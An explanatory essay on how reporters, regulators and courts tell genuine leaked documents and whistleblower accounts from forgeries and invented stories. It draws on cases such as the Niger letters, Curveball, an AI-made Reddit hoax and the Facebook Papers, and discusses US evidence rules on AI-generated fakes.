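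According to The Psychologist, earlier findings on whether hard evidence affects reporting had been equivocal, so Miceli's team combined several items into an index in a later study and found that evidence did seem to matter. The items included "I had physical evidence" and "the evidence was convincing to me". An employee with a copied test log could agree with both, while one who had only watched the crash test might agree with just the second. Because the index combines these answers, it can't show how much of the effect came from having a document.

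## How genuine disclosures are told from forged papers and invented stories

Suppose the car-seat engineer sends a reporter an email in which a manager writes "B7 again, park it". The reporter has to find out whether the manager wrote it before asking what it meant. No single test settles this for every kind of record, so reporters, regulators and courts run several checks and look for one that fails.

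### Testing a record

The reporter can start by asking the engineer how she got the email. If she was one of the recipients, she could have exported it from her own mailbox. If a colleague gave it to her, the reporter should talk to the colleague too. A source who won't say where a record came from may be protecting somebody, but one who changes the story is more worrying. In 2004 CBS aired a report on President George W. Bush's service in the Texas Air National Guard, relying on memos it got from Bill Burkett, a retired Guard officer. CBS had only photocopies, so nobody could test the ink or paper. After critics pointed out that the memos looked as if they had been typed on a modern word processor, Burkett admitted that he had misled the network about who gave them to him.

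Once the reporter has the file, he can compute its hash, a short string of characters that a program derives from the file's contents. Changing even one comma produces a different string. If he computes the hash on the day he receives the file, anyone can check later whether the file has changed since. The hash can't show whether someone forged or altered the file before that.

Metadata sometimes exposes a forgery. A file can't be an untouched original from 2019 if its metadata lists a software version released in 2022. Some mismatches are innocent, since copying a file to a memory stick often gives it a new creation date, but a mismatch that nobody can explain counts heavily against a record. Metadata that fits supports a record only a little, because forgers can edit metadata with free tools.

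Emails often carry a digital signature, which is much harder to fake. Many organisations' mail servers sign outgoing messages under a standard called DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), which engineers designed to stop spammers from forging senders' addresses. The server computes a hash of the message's body, then signs the hash and chosen header lines, such as the sender, subject and date, with a private key that only the operator of the company's internet domain should have. The operator publishes a matching public key. Anyone with that key and the original message can check the signature, even years later, and the check fails if somebody has changed a word of the signed text.

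A valid signature on the engineer's email would show that a server with the company's key had signed this exact text, with this sender and date in the header. An assistant or an intruder could still have typed the email from the manager's account. The signature doesn't show whether the message is true or what the messages before and after it said. It is also reliable only if the private key has stayed private, because a thief with the key could sign a new email with an old date.

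Many leaked emails have no signature to check. A screenshot or printout doesn't include one, and forwarding an email creates a new message without the old signature. Messages between colleagues may never leave the company's internal system, so the server may never sign them. Mailing lists and security software can also break a valid signature by adding a line to the message. A missing or failed signature is therefore weak evidence of forgery. In 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that two experts had examined a copy of a hard drive said to come from the laptop of Hunter Biden, son of the American president. The more successful of the two verified about 22,000 of the drive's nearly 129,000 emails, mainly by checking such signatures. Neither could verify most of the rest, partly because several people had handled the data carelessly.

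The reporter can also compare the email with others he knows are genuine. He would look at the signature block, the way the company numbers its tests, and whether this manager usually writes in full sentences. For courts, *Rule 901. Authenticating or Identifying Evidence* lists comparison with an authenticated specimen, by an expert or the jury, as one way to show that an item is genuine. The method works badly against a forger who has real examples to copy. It can also mislead a reader who checks a few items from a large leak and then trusts all of it. Two days before the final vote in the 2017 French presidential election, Russian military intelligence leaked emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign. According to Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, the leak mixed authentic emails with fakes, and the authentic ones made the fakes more believable.

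Details that only an insider could know are also useful. An outsider would be unlikely to invent "B7", and the reporter can ask another former employee what it means without mentioning the email. But this shows only that the writer knew the department, and the engineer would get the jargon right if she forged the email herself. A detail she couldn't have known is better evidence. If the email mentions a supplier's visit during a week when she was abroad, and the supplier confirms the visit, she probably didn't make the email up.

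Before publishing, the reporter normally asks the company for comment. If the company confirms that the document is genuine, as Meta did with its leaked chatbot rules, it almost certainly is, because a company has little reason to accept a damaging forgery as its own. A spokesman who replies "We have never sold an unsafe seat" has denied the charge but hasn't disputed that the leaked email is real. A refusal to comment is weak evidence either way.

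Asking for confirmation that a document is real can endanger the source. In 2017 the news site The Intercept showed the US government a copy of a secret intelligence report. Officials noticed creases in the pages, which suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out. They found that six people had printed it, and soon arrested one of them, Reality Winner. A reporter can lower this risk by describing the document instead of sending a copy.

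A regulator, unlike a newsroom, can order the company to produce the email from its own server and compare the two copies. If they match, it no longer matters much how carefully the engineer kept her memory stick. If the company says the email does not exist, the regulator can ask for backups and the other recipients' mailboxes.

### How little a court requires

To use a record such as a company email in a US federal trial, a party has to authenticate it. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence (*Article IX. Authentication and Identification*, 2011) requires evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what the party claims. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the email genuine. If so, the jury decides whether it is, and the company can still argue that it is a forgery.

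Testimony from a witness with knowledge is enough to meet this standard. If the engineer testifies that she received the email from her manager in March, the judge will normally admit it. Distinctive contents, such as the reference to B7 together with the manager's address, can also meet the standard. Grimm, Capra and Joseph (2017), in *Authenticating Digital Evidence*, describe emails, spreadsheets and texts as common exhibits at trial, and the same general rule governs all of them.

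The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a group of judges and lawyers that proposes changes to the federal rules, calls this a low standard. A news report that a court has "admitted" a leaked document can therefore mislead readers, because the judge may have found only that a jury could reasonably believe the person who brought it. A newspaper that has checked the signature, spoken to two recipients and obtained the company's confirmation has tested the email much more thoroughly than Rule 901 requires.

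### Testing a witness

An account given from memory has no metadata to examine, so a listener has to test the person giving it. A contract, payslips or former colleagues can confirm that she held the job she claims. It is harder to establish whether someone in that job would have seen what she describes. A car-seat engineer would see crash tests but might never attend a board meeting, so if she reports what the directors said, the listener should ask how she knows.

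Someone with technical knowledge should then question her, preferably more than once. An expert can ask for details that a true account would contain and an invented one probably wouldn't, such as how the laboratory mounted the seat or what the film showed just before the buckle opened. Asking the same question in different words a day later can expose an improvised story. Honest recollections normally differ a little, though, and a word-perfect repetition may mean she has rehearsed.

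The reporter also looks for other witnesses, and ideally finds them himself. If the engineer suggests three people, they may be friends who have already heard her version. A technician whom the reporter finds through an old staff list is more likely to be independent. He can also ask the engineer to sign a sworn statement. Perjury carries up to five years in prison under US federal law, and a newspaper facing a libel suit will want to know that its source will repeat the story in court. A refusal to sign is some evidence against her, but an honest source may also refuse out of fear.

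The *Sunday Times* of London used nearly all of these checks in 1986 on Mordechai Vanunu, who had worked for about nine years as a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona. Vanunu said an underground plant there was separating plutonium for bombs, and he had about 60 photographs he had secretly taken inside. The newspaper had reason to be careful, since three years earlier it had begun serialising the forged Hitler diaries.

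The photographs showed control panels, equipment and what appeared to be models of bomb components. They couldn't show by themselves where Vanunu had taken them or what the plant produced. The newspaper therefore had Frank Barnaby, a nuclear physicist who had once worked at Britain's atomic weapons establishment, question him at length. Barnaby later said he had asked Vanunu the same questions in different ways at different times. Vanunu, a technician, could describe the processes he had worked on but not explain all the physics. Barnaby checked whether the quantities and procedures fitted a working plutonium plant, and concluded that they did. Theodore Taylor, a former American bomb designer, studied the photographs and also found the evidence convincing. Reporters also looked into Vanunu's background and put the story to the Israeli embassy, which denied it.

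The photographs and the answers supported each other unusually well. Someone who had merely stolen the photographs would have struggled to explain to a physicist what each machine did, and a clever physicist who had invented the answers would have had no photographs.

The newspaper published on 5 October 1986 and estimated that Israel had material for 100 to 200 weapons. The estimate came from Vanunu's figures for plutonium output and from assumptions about how long the plant had run and how much plutonium each bomb needed, so it was less certain than the existence of the plant. Before the story appeared, Israeli agents had lured Vanunu to Rome and abducted him. An Israeli court convicted him of treason and espionage in 1988, which is hard to explain if he had made the story up.

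### The Niger letters and Curveball

Before the US-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003, Western governments relied on two false claims, one in forged papers and one from a lying witness. The papers purported to show that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tonnes of uranium a year. The witness, whom intelligence agencies code-named Curveball, said that Iraq was making biological weapons in laboratories mounted on trucks.

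In October 2002 an Italian named Rocco Martino offered the Niger papers to Elisabetta Burba, a journalist at the Italian magazine *Panorama*. Her editor had her give copies to the American embassy in Rome. She travelled to Niger and found the supposed deal implausible, and the magazine didn't run the story. A US State Department analyst was also suspicious. According to the US Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), one paper in the bundle described a joint military campaign by several countries, including Iraq and Iran, against the world's major powers. The analyst thought this absurd and noticed that the uranium papers had the same stamp.

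The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, received copies of the papers from the United States in February 2003. Its investigators checked the names, dates and titles against public information, much of it found through ordinary internet searches. A letter dated October 2000 carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. Another cited Niger's constitution of 1965, though the country had adopted a new one in 1999. On 7 March, the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that the papers were not authentic.

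Curveball's story took much longer to discredit. He was Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany in 1999. German intelligence questioned him and passed nearly a hundred reports to the Americans in 2000 and 2001, but would not let American officers interview him. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that the account came from an eyewitness. American officers first questioned him in March 2004. The CIA withdrew his reporting two months later, more than four years after it began. He told the *Guardian* in 2011 that he had made the story up.

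The papers were easier to refute than Curveball's story because their text was fixed and anyone with a copy could test it. ElBaradei's staff needed only one error that no genuine letter could contain. They could look for it without finding the forger, and he had no chance to explain it away. Checking Curveball's story meant questioning him or visiting the places he described, and for years American analysts could do neither. A witness can also change his story when an answer is doubted.

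Curveball's story was hard to disprove. If the laboratories were on trucks, inspectors who found an empty building had learned little. He did describe one fixed site, where he said trucks drove in to be loaded, but satellite pictures showed a wall across their route. Some analysts supposed that Iraq had put up the wall as a deception, so it hardly counted against him.

Curveball also had some of the marks of a good witness. He was an engineer, he had worked at the site he described, and he gave technical details that specialists found plausible. Experts had found Vanunu's details plausible too, so their judgement alone can't separate a true account from a false one. Checks of Curveball's position and access eventually exposed him after the invasion, when American investigators in Iraq learned that his employer had dismissed him in 1995, around the time he claimed the secret work was beginning.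 The supposed corroboration was also poor. One of the other sources behind Powell's claims was a defector whom American military intelligence had already labelled a fabricator, but the warning had not reached the people who used his report.

People believed the Niger papers for a time largely because few had read them. Starting in late 2001, Italian intelligence sent the Americans reports of the supposed deal, but not the letters themselves. An analyst reading a summary couldn't see a wrong signature or an odd stamp. Similar summaries from several governments could look like independent evidence even if they all came from the same bundle. The CIA received the papers in October 2002 but made no serious effort to authenticate them. The claim also fitted what analysts knew, since Iraq had bought uranium from Niger in the early 1980s.

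On 28 January 2003 President Bush told Congress that the British government had learned of Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in Africa. A British review under Lord Butler concluded in 2004 that Britain's claim rested on intelligence other than the forged Niger letters, so exposing the forgery did not fully settle whether Iraq had tried to buy uranium.

Two cases can't establish that forged papers are always easier to catch than invented stories. Whoever forged the Niger letters was careless. A forger who had checked who the foreign minister was, which is now very easy to do, would have made the inspectors' work much harder.

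### When forgery becomes cheap

In January 2026 a new Reddit account, Trowaway_whistleblow, posted what purported to be a software engineer's confession about an unnamed food-delivery company. The company supposedly gave each driver a "desperation score" and hid well-paid orders from drivers who accepted bad ones. The post received 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it on X drew more than 36 million views.

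Casey Newton, founder of the technology newsletter Platformer, asked the poster to prove his identity. The poster sent a picture of an Uber Eats employee badge. The next morning he sent an 18-page paper on the scoring system, with charts, formulas and a "Confidential" watermark on every page. Newton writes in Platformer that the paper fooled him at first because it looked like other AI research papers he had read, and he didn't have the technical knowledge to see that it was nonsense.

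Newton became suspicious as the poster pressed him about when he would publish and said that other reporters had the document too. Newton asked whether any current or former colleagues could help explain it. "Not really," the poster replied. Newton then uploaded the badge to Google's AI model, Gemini, which can detect SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google embeds in its AI images. The check indicated that Google's AI had generated or edited most or all of the image. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the poster said goodbye and a few hours later deleted his account on the messaging app Signal.

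Newton also showed the paper to a former engineer at a ride-sharing company, who said that companies write up their experiments in narrowly focused documents. This paper, by contrast, supported every accusation in the Reddit post, including a scheme for evading regulators that had no obvious place in a technical report. The same poster sent *The Verge* a badge, and Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* notes that the badge read "Uber Eats" instead of the expected "Uber".

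The watermark gave the clearest result, but it is the easiest check to avoid. A hoaxer who used another company's image generator, or one without a watermark, would have passed. The engineer's review would probably still have worked, and the request for colleagues might have too, although truthful insiders often refuse to involve their colleagues or give their names. The denials from Uber Eats and DoorDash proved very little, since a guilty company would probably have denied the claims too. In Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026), DoorDash's corporate affairs chief said the company wanted readers to know the post wasn't about it.

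Newton points out that for most of his career, such a document would have seemed credible largely because few people would spend the time to write 18 technical pages just to trick a reporter. Length is now almost no evidence that a document is genuine.

Bayes' rule shows that authentication matters more when forgeries are common. In the earlier invented example, the chance of a forged admission was only 0.001, and the manager's message raised the probability of a hidden harm from 10 to 82 per cent. Suppose forgery becomes easier and that chance rises to 0.036. Adding the 0.004 for genuine but misleading messages gives 0.04, so the likelihood ratio falls from 40 to 5, and the same message raises the probability to only about 36 per cent. If the regulator can then rule out forgery, the probability rises to about 85 per cent, a gain of nearly fifty percentage points, compared with three when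 forgeries were rare.

Checking takes time even when it exposes a fake, and genuine insiders wait longer for a reply while reporters do it. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes a newsletter on digital deception, told Newton that fabricators can now "bog down reporters" with material credible enough to need a review.

### What American courts propose to do about AI-made fakes

The low standard of Rule 901 looks risky if anyone can make a convincing fake, so the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted a possible Rule 901(c). Under the draft, a party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item must first present evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication. Once the party has done so, the judge may admit the item only if the side offering it shows that it is more likely than not authentic. According to the committee's draft note, a witness who recognises the item won't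 ordinarily be enough to show this, because a good fake can fool the witness too.

The committee decided in May 2026 not to propose the amendment for now, since few courts had faced the problem. The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, had surveyed judges that January (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules agenda book, 2026). Of the 931 judges who replied, 15 had seen a litigant challenge a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake (a realistic AI-made fake). Five of those 15 wanted the rules amended, compared with 55 per cent of the judges who had never seen such a challenge.

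The survey can't show how many fakes went unnoticed. One judge mentioned a Texas case in which an informant gave the government false audiovisual evidence, and prosecutors indicted an innocent person because of it. The falsehood came out in court only when the informant was sentenced for obstruction. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that nobody has established that AI produced that evidence. The survey also left out written documents, which the draft rule would cover and which make up most of what corporate insiders disclose.

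The committee heard from experts in Boston on 15 October 2026. According to Brinsa, Shira Anderson of OpenAI doubted that any scientific method would detect AI-made images in future, and Devin Norder of Meta said that people can't tell recent models' output from authentic media. The committee is also studying a draft Rule 707 on the reliability of openly AI-generated evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said the rule was more than three years from taking effect. By early November, officials were moving towards shelving the AI project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

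Rule 901(c), if the courts adopt it, could make it harder for insiders to prove that their evidence is genuine. According to Brinsa, the committee's reporter, law professor Daniel Capra, has suggested adding signs of fabrication to the note, including missing metadata, gaps in the chain of custody and the absence of the original file. An employee who photographs her screen and strips the metadata to protect herself, as whistleblowing guides advise, produces a record with all three. The company could use these signs to challenge a genuine photograph. She would then need a second recipient, or the company's own copy, to persuade the judge.

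### The liar's dividend

As fakes become common, genuine records become easier to dismiss as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the advantage this gives liars the "liar's dividend". A car-seat executive who wrote "park it" can now say that AI wrote it, and people who have heard about such forgeries may believe it.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether such denials work for politicians. In five experiments, they showed more than 15,000 American adults scandals and varied the politician's response. Politicians who called a true story misinformation kept more support than those who didn't. Suggesting that nobody can tell what is true any more helped them, as did blaming opponents and rallying supporters. The denials worked when participants read about the scandal but were largely ineffective when they saw it on video. They didn't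 reduce general trust in the media.

In a more recent study, Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier had 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, sort 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text into authentic and AI-generated. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), participants did slightly worse than chance overall. They were too ready to accept fake images and audio and to dismiss genuine video and text. Legal training didn't help, and participants were most confident about the type of material they judged least accurately.

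Both studies suggest that text is vulnerable to false denials, which is a problem for insiders because they mostly disclose emails, messages and memos. The results for video are harder to reconcile. Schiff and colleagues ran their experiments before video generators were as good as they are now, so their participants may have had more reason to trust what they saw. The tasks also differed. People asked to sort real items from fake ones know that some are fake, and may be more suspicious than someone reading the news. Neither study tested a company's denial of a leaked record, and companies don't have loyal voters to rally as politicians do.

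Courts can reject unsupported claims that evidence is fake. The draft note to Rule 901(c) cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019). In that case, an appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let the defence show the jury how easily someone can fake a text message, because the demonstration had no connection to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a court threw out a verdict after the defence lawyer called the other side's videos "manufactured" without any basis. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes guidance that judges should not accept a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists, but should not dismiss it without consideration either. In a 2025 Ontario case, *R. v. Medow*, the court accepted that deepfakes are improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera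 footage.

Wang, Cerrone and Sevier would make the challenger's first step somewhat easier than the committee's draft does. Once the challenger identified a specific reason to suspect AI, the other side would have to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic. This would catch more fakes, but it would also let companies more often force insiders to pay to prove that a genuine email is authentic.

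Newspaper readers have no judge to stop a baseless denial, but they can check how specific it is. A company that calls the engineer's email a fake has access to the manager's mailbox and the server's logs, and could let an independent examiner search them. If it offers neither that access nor a reason to think the email is fake, its denial deserves little weight. The company also runs the risk that a later subpoena will produce the same email from its own server.

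## Facebook's internal research and the charge of selective leaking

Facebook did not deny that the documents Frances Haugen took were real. It argued that she had chosen them unfairly and hadn't worked on many of the subjects they covered. Much of the dispute was about Instagram, the photo-sharing app that Facebook owns. (The company renamed itself Meta in October 2021, a few weeks after the first stories appeared.)

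### How Haugen gathered the documents

Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 as a product manager on a 200-person team that worked against election interference, according to *How Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen became the company's worst nightmare* (Morris, 2021). She began talking to Jeff Horwitz, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, around the time Facebook dissolved its Civic Integrity team and gave her a new boss. The two later discussed the leak at a conference, and *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect* (Hendrix, 2022) contains the transcript.

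Haugen had moved to Puerto Rico, then found out that Facebook didn't let its employees live there. She had to move back or leave the company, which gave her a deadline. Horwitz flew out to see her. In her last three weeks she searched Facebook's internal systems far beyond what her job required. For example, she opened an old slideshow that Instagram's managers had presented to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. Almost every morning, she expected Facebook to catch her.

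Horwitz said he never asked Haugen to take particular documents, though he admitted he was pushing her. She said his questions helped her see "where the hunger was for information" and focus on that. Her selection therefore depended partly on what a reporter thought the public needed to know, and partly on how much she could find before she left in May 2021. She may have chosen honestly, but the documents are not a random sample of Facebook's files.

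New America's *Meta's Missteps* puts the number of leaked screenshots at about 20,000. Screenshots are usually poor evidence that documents are authentic, but this hardly mattered once Facebook began arguing about what the documents meant.

CNN reported that Haugen filed at least eight complaints with the SEC alleging that Facebook was hiding research from investors and the public. Her lawyers gave Congress redacted copies. The *Journal* received some of the documents early and started publishing in September 2021. Subramaniam (2021) writes in *Here are the big takeaways from the Facebook Papers* that a consortium of 17 American news organisations reported on the redacted copies in October. Morris also lists a group of European newsrooms and the attorneys general of California, Massachusetts, Nebraska, Tennessee and Vermont.

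### What the documents added to her word

Haugen's word alone would have been weak evidence about Instagram, because she had never worked on it. Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone tweeted that she had "no direct knowledge of the topic from her work at Facebook". Fortune's *Whistleblowers run Silicon Valley now* (2021) conceded this and noted that Haugen had said so herself, but pointed out that the reports came from people who had worked on the topic.

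The documents let readers see what Facebook employees had written to their colleagues. A slide from 2019 reads, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". In an internal study of how Facebook's recommendations spread misinformation, conspiracy pages appeared within days on an account that followed only official pages of conservative figures. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, posted a message asking for calm. One employee replied that they had come to improve society and had seen only "atrophy and abdication of responsibility", according to WHYY's *The Facebook Papers*. Haugen could have described the mood inside Facebook from memory, but readers would have had to take her word that anyone had said this to a senior executive.

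At a congressional hearing in March 2021, Zuckerberg replied "I don't believe so" when asked whether Facebook's platforms harm children. The body-image slide was more than a year old by then, so researchers inside the company had already reported a harm to teenagers. But the dates don't prove that he had seen the slide or thought the researchers were right.

### Facebook's reply

On 18 October 2021 John Pinette, a Facebook vice-president, tweeted that nobody could draw fair conclusions about the company from "a curated selection out of millions of documents", as The Logic reported. Zuckerberg had already suggested something similar. After Haugen testified to the Senate, Facebook issued a statement noting that she had worked there for less than two years, had managed nobody, and had told senators at least six times that she hadn't worked on the subject they were asking about, according to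 Prasad, Murphy and colleagues (2021).

Samidh Chakrabarti, who founded the Civic Integrity team, answered that he had been at Facebook for over six years, had managed many people and had led meetings with top executives. Vice's *Facebook is trying to delegitimize and discredit Frances Haugen* reports that he supported Haugen's views on regulation and open research.

Haugen's inexperience with Instagram is a reason to doubt her interpretation of the slides, but she didn't write them, so it doesn't cast doubt on what the researchers reported. Pinette's objection is more serious, but it applies to every leak from a large company, because no insider can carry out millions of documents. To find out whether this selection misled people, one has to check what the insider or the newspapers left out about a particular claim.

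### One in three teenage girls

The body-image finding is a good test of the charge of selective leaking because Facebook published the material around it. On 29 September 2021 it released two full sets of slides with its own notes beside them, which also removed any remaining doubt that the slides were genuine.

The finding comes from a survey that Facebook's researchers reported internally in November 2019. Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* describes the method. The researchers listed 22 difficult experiences, such as loneliness, family stress and unhappiness with one's body. Each participant was asked about six of these, chosen at random, and answered yes or no to whether each had happened to them, anywhere, in the past 30 days. Anyone who said yes to at least one then got follow-up questions about one of the experiences they had reported, including whether Instagram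 had made it better, made it worse or had no impact. The researchers merged the five possible answers, from "a lot better" to "a lot worse", into three.

The "one in three" figure therefore covers only teenage girls who had already said they were unhappy with their bodies. If half of all teenage girls on Instagram felt this way in a given month (an invented figure), the same answers would mean that Instagram made the feeling worse for about one in six of all teenage girls who use it.

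The sample was also very small. Fewer than 4,000 teenagers took part in the survey, and because of the random routing, fewer than 150 teenage girls across six countries answered the questions about body image and Instagram. One third of that group is fewer than 50 girls. If they had been a proper random sample, chance alone could have moved the figure by seven or eight percentage points either way. They weren't, and the researchers did not adjust for the users who ignored the survey, so the real uncertainty is larger and nobody can calculate it.

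In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021), Pratiti Raychoudhury, then Facebook's head of research, defended the company by arguing that the *Journal* had ignored the rest of the slide. On 11 of the slide's 12 issues, girls who had the problem were more likely to say that Instagram made it better than that it made it worse. The table gives the figures for five of these issues. Where Raychoudhury didn't state the share who said "worse", the table shows the remainder after subtracting the other shares from 100%.

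| Problem the girls reported | Instagram made it better | No impact | Made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | about 32.5% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | about 13% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |

Someone who knew only the first row would think worse of Instagram than someone who saw the whole table, so the complaint about selection is fair on this point. But Raychoudhury also claimed that the slide "shows that Instagram helps many teens". Facebook's notes state repeatedly that the survey measured only what users believed and couldn't show what Instagram had caused, so the girls' answers can't prove either harm or help.

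Facebook wrote its notes two years after the slides, in the middle of a scandal, so they deserve less trust where they depend on the writer's good faith. The raw data could confirm or refute the number of girls who answered, but the purpose of the research is more open to spin. According to the notes, the researchers never meant to measure how common problems were, "contrary to the objectives stated in this slide". The slide is better evidence of what the researchers were trying to do in 2019. Still, Facebook is right that this survey was a poor way to measure how many girls Instagram harms.

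Haugen's choice of documents can't explain why so many people misunderstood the figure. Facebook's own researchers left the denominator out of the slide's headline. The Wall Street Journal (2021) included it less prominently, describing the slide as a summary of research about "teen girls who experience the issues". Raychoudhury still complained that the newspaper hadn't made the difference explicit. Other outlets, including CNN, then repeated the headline without the qualification.

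The findings on suicide changed even more as they spread. CNN reported that 13.5 per cent of teenage girls on Instagram said it made thoughts of suicide and self-injury worse. WHYY's article, from NPR, reported that 13.5 per cent of British teenage girls in a survey said their suicidal thoughts became more frequent after they joined Instagram. Judging by the table, the figure probably refers to girls who already had such thoughts, which neither report mentions.

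Another slide, in the second set, reported that 6 per cent of teenagers in the United States and 13 per cent in Britain traced suicidal thoughts to Instagram. These percentages covered only teenagers who said that at least one of their problems had started on Instagram. Facebook notes that 16 respondents traced suicidal thoughts to Instagram, which it puts at about 1 per cent of everyone surveyed, but 16 out of roughly 2,600 teenagers is closer to 0.6 per cent.

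The leak also contained a study better suited to measuring how common the problem was. According to *Research on Instagram and teens summaries from the Facebook Files*, a summary by the campaign group Fairplay, Facebook surveyed 50,590 people in ten countries in 2021. Of the teenage girls, 37 per cent said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies or appearance. The girls surveyed seem to have included those who were happy with their bodies, and the whole survey was much larger than the 2019 one, which drew over 10,000 adults and fewer than 4,000 teenagers. The answers are still self-reported, and the document doesn't explain how Facebook delivered the survey. But anyone who dismisses the concern about body image because of the 150 girls should address this study too.

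### When the missing documents matter

One slide is enough to prove that a Facebook researcher warned colleagues in 2019 that Instagram made some girls feel worse about their bodies, whatever is in the millions of documents Haugen left behind. Some of those documents might change how much the warning matters, if they showed that the team repeated the survey and got a different answer, or that managers acted on the warning. But Facebook would have any such documents and a strong reason to publish them. Raychoudhury did point to new resources for struggling teenagers, which is a relevant answer to the charge that the company ignored its researchers.

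Documents that an insider has selected are weak evidence of how common something was. Suppose a company has 1,000 internal studies, and an insider looking for evidence of harm discloses 20 that found some. There might be no others, or there might be 600 more. The reader sees the same 20 in either case, so they barely help to distinguish the two (their likelihood ratio for "common" against "rare" is close to 1). Disclosing 40 wouldn't help much, since the number she finds depends largely on how long she searches. The car-seat engineer's nine failed tests likewise prove that the buckle can open and that the laboratory knew, but not how often it opens.

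A single document can support a claim about how often something happens if its author measured it. According to one internal Facebook document in Haugen's complaints, the company removed as little as 3 to 5 per cent of hate speech. The credibility of this estimate depends on how the author made it, and hardly at all on how many other documents Haugen copied.

Haugen's documents could prove, one case at a time, that Facebook's researchers had found harms the company didn't publicise. She also told the Senate that the company consistently chose profits over safety. That claim covers thousands of decisions, including many in which Facebook may have quietly given up some growth to protect users. Her documents contain examples of the pattern, and Chakrabarti's support is some further evidence, but Pinette had a point about this claim.

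### What would settle the matter

Readers can now check whether the newspapers selected unfairly from the documents Haugen took. In November 2021, an anonymous source sent about 20,000 images and more than 800 internal documents from her leak to a laboratory at Harvard. Anyone with a free account has been able to search them since October 2023, according to GIJN's *Introducing FBarchive*. The archive's editors blacked out junior employees' names and added a glossary of Facebook's jargon.

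The documents Haugen took can't show what she left behind. Facebook could have shown what was missing by publishing all its research on teenagers, including the studies no journalist had asked about, but it released only two sets of slides. Even a full release would have covered only the studies Facebook chose to run.

Giving outside researchers access would do more to establish how many girls Instagram affects. They could draw a random sample of users, ask everyone the same question, and follow up with those who don't reply. To learn whether Instagram causes the problem, they would probably also need experiments, such as changing what some users see and comparing them with users whose feeds stay the same.

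Compelled disclosure is the best way to find out what the company knew, because an opponent can demand documents that neither the insider nor the company would have chosen to release. Requests without legal force are much weaker. In 2025, three US senators, Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley, complained to Meta that it had not fully answered earlier questions and document requests.

### The researchers who went to Congress in 2025

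In September 2025, six current and former Meta researchers sent Congress, the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission six sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents, according to Whistleblower Aid's *Multiple company whistleblowers expose Meta for repeatedly covering up dangers to kids*. Most of the disclosure concerned virtual reality (VR), in which users wear a headset and meet each other in a simulated space.

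One of the six, Jason Sattizahn, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 9 September. In the *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he alleged that Meta responded to Haugen's leak by taking control of its own research. He said lawyers reviewed sensitive studies at every stage, softened or removed findings, and had recordings and notes destroyed. He also said his team learned in Germany that children using Meta's headsets had faced demands for sex acts and nude photographs, and that Meta told him to erase the evidence.

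SpaceDaily, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that internal documents show Meta imposed new rules after the leak. Senator Blackburn's office, citing the disclosure, wrote that researchers could not ask teenagers survey questions that might lead to "things like dieting or body image concerns". If Meta followed that rule, it would have no newer version of the body-image finding for anyone to leak or subpoena.

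Meta responded much as it had to Haugen. A spokeswoman, Dani Lever, called the allegations a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". Stone said Meta had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in VR since 2022. The company denied that lawyers edited results. Lever said of the deletions that privacy law requires companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

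In his written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), Sattizahn replied that the six had never claimed Meta banned such research and had carried out many of the 180 studies themselves. The existence of the studies therefore doesn't rebut the researchers' claims. It would be relevant if Meta showed that lawyers had left most of the studies alone, because the researchers' examples can't establish how often lawyers interfered. Sattizahn did say of his own work that, with rare exceptions, lawyers edited the results in every report he published after Haugen's disclosures. Earlier drafts of those reports, if they survive, would confirm or refute this.

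On privacy, he answered that the researchers had interviewed a mother, with her consent, and collected nothing that could identify the child. The recording would have shown what the mother said, but if Meta destroyed it, only the researchers' memories remain. A written order to delete it would prove that the deletion happened, and a consent form would help to settle whether the law required the deletion. The six declarations support each other, and they are stronger for coming from people who worked on different products, but they count for less than six separate accounts would because those people prepared the disclosure together.

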